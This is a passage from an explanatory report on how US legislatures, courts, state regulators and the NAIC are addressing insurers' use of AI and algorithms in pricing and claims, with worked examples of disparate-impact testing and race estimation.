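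Plaintiffs have also sued UnitedHealthcare and Humana over nH Predict, a machine-learning tool that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. They allege that the insurers stopped paying when the predicted time ran out, without properly considering the patient's condition. One suit alleges that about 90% of the resulting denials were reversed on appeal. Even if that figure is accurate, it is weak evidence about patients who never appealed, and Swedloff's worry about underpayment centers on people who don't object.

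Drivers have accused State Farm of underpaying for totaled cars by using a valuation tool called the typical negotiation adjustment. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled, by 10 votes to 7, that about 90,000 Tennessee policyholders could not sue over it as a class. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that State Farm had a right to show it had paid individual customers fair market value. The drivers' allegation is not evidence that the tool learned to underpay from customers' silence. But the ruling matters for Swedloff's prediction because few people will sue alone over a few hundred dollars, and when they can't sue together, a learning system loses one of the signals that would make it raise its offers.

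### Who would do the work

Swedloff uses the word "regulators" for legislatures, courts and state insurance agencies together, and he addresses most of his proposals to all of them. Divided according to the powers each usually has, the work would look like this:

| Institution | Main tasks | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Decide which price differences to forbid in each kind of insurance; allow insurers to collect race data and agencies to publish claims data | Evidence of what different groups pay |
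| Insurance commissioners | Review the results of pricing models; examine software that tailors policies or gives advice; look for delay and underpayment | Technical staff and access to insurers' algorithms and data |
| Courts | Change the rule on application mistakes; decide who is liable for bad automated advice | Evidence of how an algorithm used a disputed fact or reached a recommendation |

Swedloff calls for regulators to have more expertise and information, as he did in 2014, but he doesn't estimate how many people this would take or say who would pay them. He also doesn't set a standard an algorithm must meet to pass an audit. He wants companies to update their advice software regularly but doesn't say whether regulators must review each new version, which could be permanent work rather than a single examination. Insurers may claim that their models and claims data are trade secrets,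 and he doesn't say how to settle that dispute. He complains about the existing fines but doesn't propose larger ones.

### Two more specific proposals

Cole and colleagues suggest that the NAIC add measurable benchmarks and more disclosure to its guidance on AI, and that insurers file a supplement on their AI systems with their annual statements. Regulators could then see where each company uses AI and how that changes over time. This is more practical than a general call for information, because insurers already file the statements. But a regulator could learn that a company uses AI to detect fraud without learning whether it treats claimants well. A useful benchmark would measure results, such as the share of investigated claims that prove honest and how long those claimants wait to be paid.

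Schwarcz turns to the courts, where bad faith law lets customers seek further damages when an insurer unreasonably refuses or delays payment. If an insurer that lost a lawsuit had to pay only what it already owed, it would risk little by refusing valid claims. In almost every state, however, customers seeking these damages must at least show that the insurer was wrong about coverage. Washington is one of the few states that let a customer sue over a bad-faith investigation even if the insurer was right about coverage.

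Schwarcz argues that an automated denial can injure a customer even when it is correct. He relies on research by Tom Tyler and others showing that people care whether a decision-maker listens to them and treats them with respect, regardless of whether they win. He would have courts treat a heavily automated denial without meaningful human review as strong evidence of bad faith. Some states might let a customer sue on that basis alone, while others might treat it as initial evidence that the insurer acted recklessly.

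A lawsuit can uncover facts that published claims data would not show, such as how long reviewers spent on each file and whether they could safely disagree with the software. These facts would be the same for everyone whose claim went through the same system, so Schwarcz expects class actions to be easier than in ordinary bad faith cases. He acknowledges that this could raise premiums. Human review could also make decisions less accurate, because people sometimes overrule software that is right. He thinks fairer treatment may justify these drawbacks, and that insurers could use AI to approve claims quickly while people handle the denials.

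Deciding what counts as meaningful review is harder. If a court required a minimum time, reviewers could simply wait until it had passed. If reviewers rarely overrule the software, the software may be accurate, or they may be afraid to disagree with it. People also tend to defer to a recommendation they have already seen. Schwarcz notes that a 2023 federal rule requires a qualified professional to review medical denials in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, but doesn't define the review. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews might technically satisfy it. He would have courts begin with extreme cases and work out the rest over time.

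Swedloff's proposal covers reduced payments as well as denials, but a customer has to suspect a problem before suing. The blog Property Insurance Coverage Law responded to his article by urging policyholders to ask whether software changed their estimate and whether the adjuster had authority to disagree. Someone who accepts $4,600 without knowing the loss was worth $5,000 has little reason to ask. His plan to publish claims data could help that person more, if the data included independent estimates of what losses were worth.

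Many patients could not use the new rule. More than 150 million Americans have health coverage through employer plans governed by ERISA, the federal employee benefits law, which blocks state bad faith claims. They can recover the benefits they were owed, but not damages for how the insurer handled the claim. Schwarcz acknowledges that this makes his remedy unavailable in the setting with the clearest evidence of automated denials.

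## What the NAIC and the states have done since 2020

Since 2020, regulators have come closest to Swedloff's proposals in pricing. He has wanted regulators to judge prices by their results since 2014, and Colorado and New York now expect insurers to check whether their models treat protected groups worse. Other scholars and consumer groups wanted the same thing, so regulators weren't necessarily following him. States have done less about claims, and the new rules do not make public what different groups pay for coverage or receive for losses.

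### Data sources

In September 2020 the Texas Department of Insurance issued a bulletin reminding every insurer in the state that existing law made them responsible for the accuracy of the data they used in pricing and claims, even if a vendor had supplied it. The bulletin helps a customer whose record contains a mistake, but Swedloff worries mostly about accurate data that leads to higher prices for a protected group.

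Colorado went much further in 2021. Its law applies to most companies that insure individuals, and covers their use of external consumer data, and of any algorithm that uses such data, at every stage from marketing to claims. An insurer breaks the law, regardless of intent, if its data or model correlates with a protected trait, a protected group fares disproportionately badly as a result, and the link with losses and costs cannot reasonably justify the difference. The protected traits include race, religion, sex, disability and sexual orientation.

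The law meets Swedloff's demand that regulators look at results, and it covers proxies that older bans missed. The insurance commissioner writes separate rules for each kind of insurance, which fits Swedloff's view that how to regulate depends on the coverage. But like Schwarcz's test, the law would probably let a homeowners insurer use crime data that accurately predicted thefts, which Swedloff's test might not. Under the law, insurers also need not ask customers about their race, whereas Swedloff wanted regulators to help insurers collect that information.

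In 2022 Connecticut introduced a yearly certification in which insurers declare that their use of data complies with the state's anti-discrimination laws. When the Connecticut Insurance Department adopted the NAIC's guidance on AI in 2024, its *Bulletin MC 25* kept a yearly certification for insurers based in the state. Certification gives executives a reason to ask questions before they sign, but it falls well short of what Swedloff asked for, because a company that has never compared prices by race could sign in good faith.

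Insurers often buy data and models that they may not be able to explain. In December 2025 an NAIC working group released a draft framework that would require vendors to register with state insurance departments. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* calls this requirement a key component. The framework would apply to all lines of business, according to the group's minutes (NAIC, 2025).

The industry objected. In the comment letters the NAIC (2026) collected in February, one commenter preferred a structure that would identify vendors that follow good practices and leave insurers accountable for compliance. By March the group was considering narrower registration requirements, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). The draft the NAIC (2026) released in July covers pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes auto and homeowners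 coverage. Vendors would give regulators documentation, change logs and any results of bias tests on request. A registry would show regulators which insurers had bought which products.

The registry would partly meet Swedloff's call for better information. If a regulator found a problem in a model that one insurer had bought, it could identify every other insurer using that model. But the July draft leaves out claims software, and a framework like this doesn't bind vendors until a state adopts it. These measures also haven't settled who owns a driver's telematics record, which Swedloff wanted regulators to address.

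### Model review

A state that wants to judge results needs a way to measure them. Colorado published a draft rule in September 2023 that shows how a quantitative test for disparate impact could work. It applied to life insurers that use external consumer data to decide whom to cover and at what price:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address.
2. It compares approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants, allowing for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and amount of coverage.
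3. It makes the same comparison for the premium per $1,000 of coverage.
4. If a difference is statistically significant and reaches five percentage points in approvals or 5% in premiums, the insurer tests its external data to find out what contributes to the gap.

For example, if the insurer approved 90% of white applicants and 83% of otherwise similar Black applicants, the seven-point difference would trigger the fourth step, provided it was statistically significant. Unlike Swedloff's test, the draft has a fixed threshold, which gives insurers a clear rule but lets a real gap of 4% pass without further inquiry.

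The first step is necessary because most insurers don't record race. The draft used a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from a person's first name, surname and neighborhood. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. The odds that the applicant is Black are 1.5 to 1. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among white people as among Black people, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1. If the applicant's neighborhood is home to 3% of the state's Black residents and 1% of its white residents, the odds triple to 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, first names, surnames and neighborhoods are unrelated.

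An insurer can use these probabilities directly or assign each person to the likeliest group. Either way, errors can make a price gap look smaller than it is. Suppose Black customers pay an average of $1.06 per $1,000 of coverage and white customers pay $1.00, a gap of 6%. If 20% of the people labeled Black are white, and 10% of those labeled white are Black, the averages for the labeled groups become about $1.048 and $1.006. The measured gap is then 4.2%, and the insurer passes a test it should have failed.

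That example assumes that the mistakes have nothing to do with price. In auto and homeowners insurance they often will, because insurers use addresses to set prices and the method uses addresses to estimate race. Here is another invented example, with 100 customers in each group:

| | Black customers | White customers | Annual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood X | 60 | 20 | $1,200 |
| Neighborhood Y | 40 | 80 | $1,000 |

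Black customers pay $1,120 on average and white customers $1,040, a gap of $80. An estimate based only on address, with everyone in X labeled Black and everyone in Y labeled white, would produce a gap of $200. Using names as well would correct some of these mistakes but not all. Regulators could check the estimates by asking a sample of customers to state their own race, which is a good argument for Swedloff's plan to collect the data. The method also doesn't work for disability or sexual orientation, which Colorado protects too.

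Colorado's governance rule for life insurers, in effect since November 2023, requires them to keep an inventory of external data and models, test for unfair discrimination, make senior managers and the board responsible for oversight, and report to the state. Amendments effective October 15, 2025 extended the rule to private auto insurers and health plans, but not to homeowners insurance, the source of Swedloff's hardest example. The NAIC (2026) list of state measures, as updated on May 1, 2026, included Colorado's governance rule and its amendments but no separate Colorado rule on quantitative testing.

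The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on December 4, 2023. It calls for insurers to maintain a written program for using AI responsibly, with managers in charge, risk controls and vendor oversight. Regulators may ask to see the records during an investigation. As the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains, the bulletin is not a model law, and it restates that insurers must comply with existing insurance laws when AI makes or supports a decision. It encourages testing for bias but sets no required test or limit on disparities.

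By May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the NAIC's bulletin. The NAIC listed California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately because they have their own insurance rules or guidance. Adoption had slowed, with only Hawaii joining between April 2025 and May 2026. The bulletin partly meets Swedloff's call for regulators to look inside insurers' systems, but an insurer could follow every recommended procedure and still not learn whether its prices burden one group more than others.

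NAIC members disagreed about how far to go. In the final debate, one speaker doubted that regulators could yet identify some unintentional effects, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. Iowa abstained from the committee vote but adopted the bulletin in November 2024. The NAIC had been encouraging insurers to avoid proxy discrimination since August 2020, when it agreed on a set of AI principles. Some of the states in its list acted four years later.

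On July 11, 2024, New York issued a circular letter on underwriting and pricing that covers all insurers authorized in the state. It is much more demanding than the letter the state sent life insurers in 2019. An insurer can no longer rely mainly on showing that no prohibited trait entered its calculations. Bailey (2024), in *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers*, expected other regulators to follow the draft version.

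An insurer must first assess whether its data or AI system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, the insurer must look for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the effect. If it finds one, it must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs. The letter suggests several statistics, including the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favorable outcomes by another's. In the earlier example, with approval rates of 83% and 90%, the ratio is about 0.92. The letter does not set a minimum acceptable ratio.

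This comes closest to Swedloff's test for pricing, and it adds a search for alternatives that he did not specify. It expects insurers to test for groups whose membership they know or can reasonably infer. But the insurer judges its own reasons first, and Swedloff would probably distrust any it came up with after finding a gap. The letter also states the department's reading of existing law, so a court that disagreed could reject parts of it.

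### Claims

In 2022, before the NAIC wrote its bulletin, California's Department of Insurance issued a notice in response to allegations of racial bias in marketing, pricing, underwriting and claims. The department told insurers to make sure that their data and algorithms complied with the law, but it created no new test for delayed or underpaid claims, which were Swedloff's main concerns.

The suit against State Farm began later that year. The plaintiffs accuse the company of breaking the federal Fair Housing Act. *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, a page by their lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, says State Farm's algorithms flagged Black homeowners' claims for more scrutiny than white homeowners' claims. The evidence for a wider pattern comes from the New York University survey, which compared Black and white customers' accounts of how State Farm had handled their claims. The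 39% difference in requests for more information is relative, so it could mean a gap between 10% and about 14%, or between 50% and about 70%.

The survey also relied on respondents' memories and could not observe the software. Differences in the damage or the size of the claims might explain part of the gap. But customers had little access to better evidence, because State Farm holds the claim files and regulators do not publish the comparisons Swedloff wanted. According to Bloomberg Law, the judge dismissed some of the legal claims in 2023 because the homeowners had not shown how the alleged discrimination damaged their property. The ruling did not decide whether State Farm had discriminated, and the plaintiffs' lawyers still describe the case as a proposed class action.

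California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, addresses automated denials, which have caused the most concern in health insurance. It applies to state-regulated health plans and insurers when they use automated tools to decide whether care is medically necessary. The tools must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about a group. Only a physician or other qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care because it is not medically necessary. State regulators can inspect the tools.

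The inspection power and the focus on individual patients partly meet Swedloff's proposals. The law barely addresses insurers that approve a claim but pay too little, and a doctor's cursory review might satisfy it, as it might the Medicare Advantage rule. California also cannot apply the law to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, because ERISA generally exempts those plans from state insurance law.

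ERISA does not cover government employers, which gives states more room to protect their own workers. *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026) reported that Connecticut announced rules in September 2026 on insurers' use of AI in those plans. On December 4, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported a broader proposal that would require insurers to keep testing their systems and be able to stop AI from taking unauthorized actions. Continued testing would suit Swedloff's example of software that gradually learns to underpay, because an inspection before launch would find nothing wrong. It would work only if insurers tested what customers received, since the software may look accurate if the test treats past settlements as correct.

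### Regulatory capacity

In May 2025 the NAIC asked for views on a model law on AI. Unlike a bulletin, a model law could create new duties once a state enacted it. Insurers' trade groups argued that existing laws were enough. They said that bans on unfair discrimination and unfair claims practices already apply whatever technology a company uses, and that new rules could make insurers document the same decision twice. Companies operating in many states also want to avoid a different AI law in each one. The trade groups' argument is reasonable for conduct that is already illegal, but it does not address Swedloff's complaint that many laws never covered disparate impact.

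Regulators partly accept the industry's argument, since their bulletin relies on existing law, but they say they can't enforce that law without seeing how insurers use AI. Consumer advocates want firmer duties. One such group, the Center for Economic Justice, criticized the bulletin for focusing on insurers' procedures instead of what happened to consumers. The law professor Peter Kochenburger complained to InsuranceNewsNet that regulators had moved slowly after agreeing on principles in 2020.

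Experience with the bulletin doesn't settle the dispute. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) found no sign of significant enforcement by May 2025, which could mean that insurers were obeying the law or that regulators weren't finding violations. According to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025), a working group discussed the next steps on a model law that fall. The group's more immediate project was a questionnaire for examining insurers, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement.

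Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that trade groups had heavily criticized this too, and that ten insurers were due to take part in a pilot. In comments to the NAIC, the American Council of Life Insurers asked regulators to develop the tool more fully before trying it, and raised concerns about complexity and confidentiality. Twelve states began the pilot in March 2026. Some used the questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them separately, according to the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) minutes.

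The September 2026 draft of the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four parts, which let regulators ask how many AI systems a company uses, how it governs them, how its high-risk models work and what data they use. The summary of changes says regulators now explicitly ask for an inventory of models. For high-risk models, they can ask how the insurer tests for unfair discrimination and whether performance gets worse over time. The list of data types includes race, income, social media, voice analysis and driving behavior.

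The draft also covers generalized linear models, a statistical method that insurers used long before the current interest in AI, for example to help predict accidents from a driver's age. Including them makes sense because simple models can use proxies too, but regulators can limit their questions if a company uses only these models. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC broadened the pilot's scope.

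Swedloff wanted regulators to have more information, and the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* would give them a practical way to get it. But its use is optional, the insurer decides which models count as high risk, and the answers stay confidential under state law. None of its four questionnaires requires a table of prices or claim payments by race. An examiner could learn that a company tests for discrimination but still have to ask separately for the results.

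Regulators also have to be able to judge insurers' answers. The NAIC has actuaries who help states review pricing models, which partly meets Swedloff's call for expertise, but checking an AI system that handles claims is a different task. At the working group's August 2026 meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, said insurers' most common answer to questions about governance is that a human is involved. He had seen little documentation of how they put this into practice, although AM Best does not collect such evidence systematically. He suggested asking for an example of a person who had challenged or stopped a decision, which would be harder to fake than a written policy.

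Imsirovic also warned that approving a model may not be the same as approving how a company uses it. A vendor can update the model, or an insurer can allow it to take new actions. A yearly questionnaire could miss a change that mattered to thousands of customers.

The next version of the questionnaire was due for a second round of public comment before the NAIC considered adopting it at its fall 2026 meeting, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. If the NAIC adopted it, each state would still decide whether and how to use it. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported in November that California, one of the pilot states, had separately asked insurers how they use AI and planned to hear from the public about it.

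State regulators could lose some of this authority to Washington. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order alone cannot repeal a state law. Six months later, Levy (2026) found in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI while Congress had stalled. In June 2026, two House members released a bipartisan draft bill that would prohibit states from regulating the development of AI (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*).

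A ban on regulating AI development would not obviously cover most insurance rules, which govern how companies use AI. The NAIC's plan for outside vendors might be more exposed because it seeks information from developers about their models. The McCarran-Ferguson Act also gives state insurance laws a protection that state laws on other industries lack. A federal law generally does not override a state law regulating insurance unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. Congress can change that, but a general AI bill would probably have to mention insurance to override Colorado's rules or New York's authority to test insurers' prices.
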